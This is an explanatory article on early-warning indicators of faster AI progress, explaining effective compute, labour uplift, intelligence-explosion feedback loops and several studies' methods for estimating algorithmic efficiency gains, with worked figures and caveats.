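# Early-warning indicators of faster AI progress: algorithmic efficiency, compute costs and leaks

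## What an early warning of faster AI progress would have to show

An early-warning indicator of faster AI progress is a measurement that changes when AI development starts to speed up, early enough for someone to act. Forecasters need such indicators to revise their timelines, and regulators need them to know when existing rules have stopped keeping pace. Some developers have also tied commitments to faster progress. The safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Ajeya Cotra's paraphrase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. To check such a condition, an observer needs a measure of progress,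 an earlier and a later rate to compare, and a way to separate AI's contribution from other changes.

### How developers make a model, and what counts as progress

A language model starts as a large set of random numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through it. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of one), and the training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The standard score for this stage is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. It measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen, averaged per token, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a program, and the developer rewards good results so that the model produces them more often. After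 that, people use the model.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the hardware used to train one frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. "Frontier" here means the most capable models in existence, including unreleased ones, because a company can use those for its own research before the public sees them.

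Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, keep them 40% busy for 100 days, and the total comes to about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. More training compute generally gives a better model, but so do better methods. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, whether the saving comes from better algorithms or better data. The research group Epoch AI combines the two in a single quantity:

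effective compute = training compute × accumulated gain in efficiency

If a developer trains with three times last year's compute, and its methods now need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown ninefold. The rate of efficiency improvement is uncertain. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

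The formula simplifies by assuming that an innovation saves the same factor on every training run, but some innovations are scale-dependent and save more on larger runs. It also doesn't describe distillation well, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute, but the saving applied only to a capability that some model already had. This kind of catch-up progress can be very fast while the frontier advances at its usual speed.

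### Level, rate and change of rate

Exponential growth is easy to mistake for acceleration because each year's absolute gain is bigger than the last. The invented figures below compare two scenarios in which a capability score rises 15 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. After year 2, progress in one scenario doubles in speed.

| Year | Steady: effective compute | Steady: score | Steady: points gained | Faster: effective compute | Faster: score | Faster: points gained |
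| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | – | 1 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 115 | 15 | 10 | 115 | 15 |
| 2 | 100 | 130 | 15 | 100 | 130 | 15 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 145 | 15 | 10,000 | 160 | 30 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 160 | 15 | 1,000,000 | 190 | 30 |

The score is a level, and the points gained in a year are a rate. In the steady world, effective compute grows ten-thousandfold in four years without any acceleration. Only the move from 15 to 30 points a year is an acceleration, and the trend breaks on the date it happens. At double the speed, two years' growth happens in one, so the yearly growth factor for effective compute rises from 10 to 100, not to 20.

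Two real measures work roughly like the score in the table. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines models' results on many benchmarks into one scale. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Steady progress on this measure means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals.

A trend break takes time to become visible. Four months after the break in the table, the faster world is only 5 points ahead, a gap that a single unusually good model could explain. Benjamin Todd faced this problem in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* On Anthropic's own version of the index, its Claude Mythos Preview model appeared to represent six months of progress in two. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, Anthropic catching up after a slow period, or an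 unusually large training run. A one-time increase in training compute raises capability without changing the long-run rate of progress.

### Three quantities that all go by "multiplier"

A compute multiplier is the factor by which one or more innovations cut the compute needed for the same result. A training method that gets the same result with half the FLOP has a multiplier of 2. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI progress as a whole is than it would be without help from AI. Confusing labour uplift with the progress multiplier greatly changes how alarming a number sounds.

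Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines labour uplift as the number X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and swapping them for staff who worked X times faster at everything, including meetings. Finishing the current to-do list X times faster is a weaker claim, since some of the tasks may be there only because AI made them quick to do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warned in a survey of AI use that measures of speed probably overstate gains in value for this reason.

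Redwood Research converts uplift into progress by first estimating research speed as uplift<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>. With experiment compute unchanged, an uplift of 4 makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Roughly a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up, so the progress multiplier is ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, a little over 1.75. The exponents are guesses. Redwood also finds values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for the uplift exponent, which would give multipliers of about 1.3 and 2.1.

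Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but the same arithmetic implies a much smaller speedup in AI progress. Thomas Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else, and gets an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Under Redwood's formula, that makes research about 1.8 times as fast and AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. These estimates may be too high, because AI can write wordier code and code that nobody much needed, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Any help AI gives with the rest of a researcher's job would raise the estimates.

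On Redwood's numbers, a progress multiplier of 2 requires an uplift of about 5.3. Cotra estimated 4 to 9 when trying to explain METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Kwa gives 3.5, but only for doubling research speed, which is an easier target.

### Why a speed-up could feed on itself

AI that speeds up AI research could produce better AI sooner, and the better AI could speed up the research again. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". Diminishing returns counteract this effect, since researchers make the easy discoveries first. Scarce compute does too, because researchers need the same chips to test different ideas.

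A toy model from Forethought shows how diminishing returns affect a feedback loop in which automated researchers improve the software they run on. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes three months. If the number of papers needed triples again, the one after takes four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and later doublings come sooner still if the number of papers keeps growing at that rate. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the one before.

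Researchers summarise the real-world equivalent as the returns to software research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If that number is above 1, progress accelerates. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and gives roughly even odds that the software loop alone would accelerate. Epoch AI is more doubtful, because much of the recorded efficiency gain may come from a few scale-dependent innovations that helped because training runs grew. If so, the estimates count gains that depended on compute as returns to research, and a loop on fixed hardware would be weaker than they imply.

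Even the doubters think AI progress could speed up a lot. Epoch AI's essay gives roughly a 15% chance that software efficiency will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, but thought progress might still run 2 to 20 times faster.

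The two versions of the toy model look identical through the first doubling, which leaves little time for early warning. In the accelerating version, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the whole infinite series fits into eight months. That figure is not a literal forecast, because training a new leading model took about three months when Forethought wrote, and there are physical limits. Even so, an indicator published once a year would be almost useless for warning of a loop of this kind.

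### Four tests for an indicator

A good indicator changes early. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That judgement came nearly four months later, even though the reviewers had extensive access to private data. Results from tests of whether models can do AI research tasks should change sooner, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) classes such tests as leading indicators.

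Outsiders also have to be able to measure the indicator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Chan and colleagues think third parties could estimate researcher headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources. For more sensitive data, such as how much AI is involved in high-stakes research decisions, they suggest confidential reporting to governments.

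An indicator should respond to little besides the pace of progress, and most candidates do badly on this test. Todd noted in spring 2026 that the rental price of AI chips, which had historically fallen by around 30% a year, had risen 30% in four months. That could mean AI labour was becoming more valuable, or it could be a temporary effect of one popular coding product. Even inside information doesn't remove the problem. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, while Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half after allowing for growth in research compute.

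Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. Benchmark questions can end up in training data, and developers can leave out weak results. Staff survey results depend heavily on how the company asks. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought the survey in it provided little evidence about risk, given its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Todd considers revenue the hardest measure to game, since customers have to pay. But the faster growth in frontier revenue in early 2026 owed a lot to Anthropic gaining ground on OpenAI, so revenue does poorly on the test of ruling out other causes.

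Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics because their weaknesses differ. If code output rises eightfold but capability scores keep rising at their old rate, the extra code has probably done little to speed up AI progress.

### Inputs, outputs and events

Inputs are what developers put into making a model, and outputs are what they get from it. Comparing the two helps identify why progress sped up. If capability scores rise faster while training compute grows at its old rate, the likely cause is better algorithms or data, and the next question is how much AI contributed to those improvements. If training compute also grew faster, that may explain the whole speedup. Events are single occurrences, so they don't show a trend, but a leak can reveal an unreleased model that no public benchmark covers.

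| Kind | Indicator | What it is | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Training compute | FLOP that go into training a model | Developers often keep it private |
| Input | Price of compute | Hourly rent of an AI chip | Moves with customer demand too |
| Input | Algorithmic progress | Fall in training compute for a fixed capability | Hard to estimate without training compute figures |
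| Input | Labour uplift | Researchers' speed with AI against without | Rests largely on staff estimates |
| Output | Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmark results on one scale | One large training run can look like a trend |
| Output | Time horizon | Length of task a model can complete | Models outgrow the longest tasks |
| Output | Pretraining loss | Error in predicting unseen text | Depends on the text, and outsiders rarely see it |
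| Output | Price of AI output | Cost of model work of a fixed quality | Mixes software gains with cheaper chips and thinner margins |
| Output | Revenue | What customers pay developers | Shifts with market share |
| Event | Leak | Unplanned release of a model, its outputs or facts about it beyond the developer's control | Irregular and hard to verify |
| Event | Declared threshold | A developer's statement that its models have crossed a set line | The developer picks the wording and the date |

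## Estimating how fast training algorithms improve

Outsiders estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much training compute equally capable models from different dates needed. Models rarely match exactly in capability, so researchers fit an equation to many models at once. All three studies below in effect divide the gain over time that compute does not explain by the gain that extra compute brings. Most of the problems with these estimates come from the denominator.

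Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. In this model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Efficiency here mainly refers to how much compute it takes to run AI, but Tadepalli also draws on estimates of training efficiency.

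### Fitting a trend to models from 2012 to 2023

Much of the later work starts from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which is based on old research papers. The paper covers more than 400 language models with published scores on three standard sets of text, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. The method needs each model's publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), amount of training text and pretraining loss, which were all available for about 231 of the models.

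They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into it:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited resources. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow, and the exponents α and β set how quickly. To represent algorithmic progress, the researchers multiplied N and D by efficiency terms that grow with the calendar:

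effective N = N × e<sup>n(Y − Y₀)</sup>

effective D = D × e<sup>d(Y − Y₀)</sup>

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. If n is 0.5, a model published two years after the reference year performs like one with 2.7 times as many parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the growth rates of effective parameters (n) and effective data (d) add up. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore halves every ln 2/(n + d) years.

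The team tried around 90 forms of the equation and tested each on models left out of the fit. In the preprint, the preferred form gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. The published version revised this to 6.1 months, and pooling different forms of the equation gave 7.5. Its abstract rounds the result to about 8 months, with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22.

A halving time converts into a yearly factor like this:

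yearly factor = 2<sup>12 / halving time in months</sup>

If the compute needed to train a model to a given capability halves every 8 months, it falls by a factor of 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8, each year. After two years it has halved three times, so a capability that first took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take an eighth as much.

| Figure | Halving time | Yearly factor | Compute needed two years after a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run |
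| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow end of the interval | 22 months | 1.5 | 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Rounded estimate | 8 months | 2.8 | 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Preferred equation, published version | 6.1 months | 3.9 | 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Fast end of the interval | 2 months | 64 | 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

After two years, the ends of the interval differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. Compounding also makes long extrapolations suspect. The trend implies a 22,000-fold saving from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

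The method detects acceleration poorly because its equation assumes a constant rate of progress. The researchers checked for a one-time change by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was higher after every cutoff, but only slightly except for 2017. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speedup and warned that their test could easily miss a smaller one. They also couldn't tell the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, or cleanly separate either from the growth in compute over the same period.

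A more damaging objection is that the equation gives every developer the same efficiency on the same date. If developers with weaker methods compensate by training on more data, huge datasets will be paired with mediocre results. The fit will then underestimate how much data helps and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a hint of this in the exponent β, which is around 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithms fixed but around 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit.

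Taken at face value, that gap means the growth rate is about nine times too high, so a halving time of 8 months would become six years. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the size of the models in their dataset. The bias could also go the other way if the developers with the best methods also have the most data. When Whitfill simulated true progress of 45% a year, the method returned 93% or 16.5%, depending on which of the two patterns held. Ho wrote in Epoch AI's essay that the criticism might be devastating for the estimate.

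### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Prediction error on old Wikipedia text is an awkward measure of what current models can do. Benchmarks of useful skills are more relevant, but models often reach the top scores within a year or two, which is too short to show a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by joining many short-lived benchmarks into one long series. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind collaborated on the work, and Google DeepMind paid for it.

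The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. It predicts each score from three numbers:

score = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

C<sub>m</sub> is the model's ability, D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and α<sub>b</sub> is the slope that sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitting program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

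Benchmarks can be joined because some models have taken more than one of them. For example, model A might score 50% on an easy test and model B 50% on a hard one, with neither taking the other's test. A third model that took both might score 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's ability is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, above the easy test's difficulty and 1.39 below the hard test's. The two difficulties are therefore 2.77 units apart, and so are the abilities of A and B.

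The units are arbitrary. Ho, Denain and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same equation on a different scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the current version gives every other model a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included, since a score near either extreme is weak evidence of the model's ability.

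A benchmark's slope affects how much its score changes as models improve. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Moving from ECI 140 to 150 should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone watching only ARC-AGI could mistake ordinary progress for a leap. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that only differences between models' ECI values and changes in the slope of the ECI trend are meaningful, not the absolute values.

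A single number leaves out some of a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models, for example, did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Developers might also tune their models for the benchmarks they advertise. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported than on ones they hadn't, but a gap of that size could easily have been chance.

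### From capability scores to compute savings

To turn abilities into a rate of algorithmic progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues related them to training compute F:

C<sub>m</sub> = k ln F + b

Here k is how much ability rises when compute grows, and b is the part of ability that compute does not explain. Better algorithms and data raise b.

They first estimated k from families of models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Algorithms and data barely differ within a family, so the slope of ability against ln F should reflect compute alone. This improves on the 2024 method, which had to separate the effects of compute and algorithms while both were changing. They then used k to calculate b for each frontier model and measured how much b rose at the frontier in a year (Δb). They excluded distilled models because those get part of their ability from a teacher whose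 training compute isn't included in F.

The saving follows from a line of algebra. Suppose a given ability takes F₁ in one year and F₂ a year later. Then k ln F₁ + b = k ln F₂ + b + Δb, which rearranges to:

F₁/F₂ = e<sup>Δb/k</sup>

Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models each.

| Family used for k | k | Δb per year | Δb/k | Yearly saving (95% interval) | Compute needed two years after a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run |
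| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.67 | about 5× (2–10) | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.30 | about 4× (1–10) | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 3.33 | about 20× (7–50) | 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

The rounded inputs for LLaMA 3.1 would give 28 rather than 20. Averaging across families gives k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, which imply a central estimate of about a sixfold improvement a year, or a halving time of 4.6 months. The researchers trust LLaMA 3.1 least because they can't explain its low k, but they had no strong reason to drop it.

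Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. With Δb held at 0.30, lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the yearly saving from 4.5-fold to 12-fold. Results from other methods differ about as much. Estimating k from all models together gives savings of about 3 times a year, which is probably too low because newer models also have better algorithms, and this method attributes the resulting gains to compute. An ordinary regression gives 20 times a year. Finding later models that reached the same ability with less compute gives a median of 10, but individual results range from 2 to 400. This last method can be badly wrong over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, which as an annual rate would be 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million.

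If algorithmic progress doubled in speed, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold. Both figures fall within the range of 1 to 50 that the three families span, so a single estimate is nearly useless for detecting the speedup. Comparing two periods works better because an error in k largely cancels. If Δb rises from 0.3 to 0.6, algorithmic progress has doubled in speed whichever k is right. The comparison can mislead if the growth rate of training compute changes at the same time, because b is calculated by subtracting k ln F from ability. If k is set too low, faster growth in compute would look like faster algorithmic progress.

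### Separating shared progress from one developer's methods

Both methods described so far measure the field as a whole. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate shared progress from individual companies' advantages. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute used for that reasoning.

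Their regression predicts the logit of a model's score, ln(y/(1 − y)), after correcting the score y for lucky guesses:

logit(score) = constant + β log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect is the improvement common to models from the same stretch of time, whoever made them. The developer effect is what a company's models have in common beyond that, and the model effect is whatever remains. Mertens and colleagues estimated that ten times more compute raises the logit by 0.789. Models from July 2024 to March 2025 did better by 0.692 than models from October 2022 to September 2023 with the same compute. Dividing one by the other gives the compute saving:

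10<sup>0.692/0.789</sup> ≈ 7.5

So matching a late model's score with the shared methods of the earliest period would have taken 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 per year, halving every 6 to 7 months. These figures are close to those published by Ho and colleagues, even though the models, test and equation all differ.

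The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The dataset has a middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, whose effect is 0.702. Taken literally, the estimates imply that all of the shared progress happened before the middle period and none after it, which is hard to believe, but the standard errors are large enough to hide much later progress. Among the 122 models from major developers, the period effect for the latest models drops to 0.307, with a standard error of 0.230. The same arithmetic then gives a saving of only about 2.2-fold, and the data can't rule out no saving at all. The 7.5-fold estimate therefore depends heavily on small developers, who matter less for spotting acceleration at the frontier.

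The differences between companies are bigger than the shared gain. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft 60.5 times as much, the largest difference. Microsoft's estimate probably reflects small models more than the frontier. Epoch AI uses Microsoft's Phi models as an example of how far synthetic data (text that other models generate) can cut training compute. The usual way of counting training compute ignores what went into the model that generated the data. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the standard errors are nearly as large as the estimated advantages. Within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

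This spread supports Whitfill's complaint about treating all developers alike. It also makes a trend break harder to identify, because the average improves when an unusually efficient company releases several models in one quarter, even if nobody's methods have improved. An observer should compare each company with its own earlier models before concluding that the field has sped up.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Efficiency contributed much more to catch-up progress below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and close to 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

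The frontier result also depends on doubtful inputs. The companies don't publish the size or training data of many of their largest models, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which imply that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at around 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as the largest known training run, so the estimate for GPT-4.5 may be several times too high. Compute was still the main driver of frontier progress when Mertens and colleagues removed these estimates, but the exact split between compute and algorithms is very uncertain.

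### Updating an estimate with the data that remain

To get a current figure, an observer needs each model's training compute, capability score and release date. They also need a trustworthy value of k, preferably from a recent family of models that share a training recipe.

With those, the Rosetta Stone method can be applied to the public index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 points. The average k of 0.168 therefore corresponds to 4 points per unit of ln F, or about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute.

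Suppose a new frontier model scores 13 points above the best model of a year earlier, roughly the yearly gain in the paper's data, and uses five times as much training compute, in line with the growth rate for the biggest models in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The extra compute accounts for 4 × ln 5, or 6.4 points. The other 6.6 points come from better algorithms and data, which cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of e<sup>6.6/4</sup>, or a little over five.

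Any error in the compute ratio changes the estimated saving by the same factor. If compute actually grew tenfold, the saving drops to 2.6, and if it grew only 2.5-fold, the saving rises to 10. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 162.5, with an interval from about 159 to 166. A 3-point error changes the estimated saving by a factor of 2.1. An observer therefore can't distinguish normal progress from twice the normal speed using a single pair of models, and has to wait for several releases or obtain better compute figures.

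Better compute figures are the hard part. Ho and colleagues could take parameter counts and dataset sizes from around 200 research papers. For the leading proprietary models, several of these inputs are now missing:

- **Parameters and training tokens.** Without them, an outsider can't use the formula 6 × N × D, and has to rely on estimates like the one for GPT-4.5. Open-weight models are easier, since anyone can count their parameters.
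- **Compute used after pretraining.** Epoch AI found too little public data to work out a growth trend, although reinforcement learning now matters a great deal. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year for efficiency gains at this stage, without explaining where it comes from.
- **Distillation and synthetic data.** Ho, Denain and colleagues note that developers often don't disclose either. They suspect that OpenAI's o3 may itself be partly distilled from GPT-4.5, in which case removing distilled models from the data won't remove all of them.

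Capability scores are easier to obtain, because outsiders can test any model they can access. But the Hugging Face leaderboard that supplied most of the scores for Mertens and colleagues stopped in March 2025. A replacement estimate would need a new common test and compute figures that cover reasoning models.

Financial filings can fill some of the gaps. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, Epoch AI used their filings to find how much they had spent on research compute. Researchers still have to convert spending into FLOP, and a company-wide total doesn't show how much went into one model. Researchers can also estimate efficiency from prices, without knowing a developer's training compute.

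Sources disagree more widely than any one study suggests. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the saving depends on how much compute a developer uses. An observer should therefore use the same method and the same set of models every year. Switching from Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8 times a year to the Rosetta Stone paper's estimate of 6 would look like a 70% increase in the speed of progress, even though only the method had changed.

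## Why estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3 to 60 times a year

The studies behind these estimates mostly measure different things. The standard 3-fold estimate is based on pretraining loss from 2012 to 2023, while the 60-fold estimate is based on the cheapest models to reach given benchmark scores from 2023 to 2025. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training and copying from stronger models, which pretraining loss largely leaves out. Estimates also depend on which older algorithm a study uses for comparison and how much compute it assumes. These choices greatly affect forecasts. In simulations by Tadepalli, AI progress on fixed hardware keeps accelerating in 85% of the runs in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

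### Catching up with existing models

Catch-up progress is fairly easy to measure, because it only takes release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) picks out the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The slope of the line gives the yearly saving, which varies enormously from score to score:

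| Score reached | Models on the line | Yearly saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |

The median across all the scores is 16-fold a year. A weighted average, using weights MIRI chose by judgement, is 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60. Excluding the line for a single score, 45, lowers that average to about 25-fold.

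The line for a score of 45 starts with Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. About a week after its release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less compute, but training methods had not improved that much in a week. Critics objected that the estimate resulted mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using more compute. Meta's final training run for the Llama model took about 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, while DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million hours on weaker ones (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*).

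But removing both models only lowers the weighted average to 44 and leaves the median at 16, so they can't explain most of the result. The critics still have a point, because catching up with an inefficient leading model is easier than catching up with an efficient one, and a single average describes neither case well. Separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and with GPT, Claude or Gemini would be more useful.

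Several other things push the estimate up. Newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks in the index. GPT-4, a very large model, is the first in the data to pass the scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20. Smaller models without a usable compute estimate had probably passed some of these scores earlier, which would make the starting compute for those scores too high. Developers have also shifted some computation from training models to running them. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold gain a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and writes so many more tokens that it costs more to run.

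Most of this doesn't matter for questions about how capabilities spread. A regulator who wants to know when a smaller developer could afford to train today's most dangerous model has little reason to care whether the saving comes from new ideas or from copying. MIRI expects the training compute needed to match a given model to fall 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so MIRI predicted that some model would match its score with around 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by September 2026. A critic who considered the method unreliable still made a similar forecast of 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a 13-fold saving.

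Catch-up is a poor early warning of faster progress at the frontier, because it can be measured only after one developer reaches a capability and another matches it with less compute. In MIRI's data, only one model had set a record for least compute at the highest score, 65, so no rate could be calculated there. Catch-up could also speed up because developers get better at copying, without any change at the frontier.

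Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well older methods would perform with today's compute. Nobody trains giant models with outdated methods to find out, so researchers train small ones at several sizes and extrapolate the trend. This works only if they know how the benefit of each innovation changes with scale.

### Gains that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, tries to explain the 22,000-fold saving in Ho and colleagues' trend through individual innovations. The researchers trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. They tested optimisers, which adjust the weights during training, along with ways of encoding word order and several other standard parts. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Together, the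 changes, including the move to a newer kind of network, saved 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7-fold. Multiplying savings reported in different papers risks the same overestimate.

The Transformer, which developers began adopting in 2017, processes all the words of a training passage in parallel, whereas the older LSTM works through them in order. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, but only 1/29 to reach a harder one. If the trend continued to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for compute in 2023, the Transformer would need only 1/352 of the LSTM's compute.

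Gundlach and colleagues identified a second scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. The 2022 Chinchilla paper found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The two recipes perform about equally well in small training runs, but Chinchilla's does better in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from published scaling laws, without training new models, that the switch reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels.

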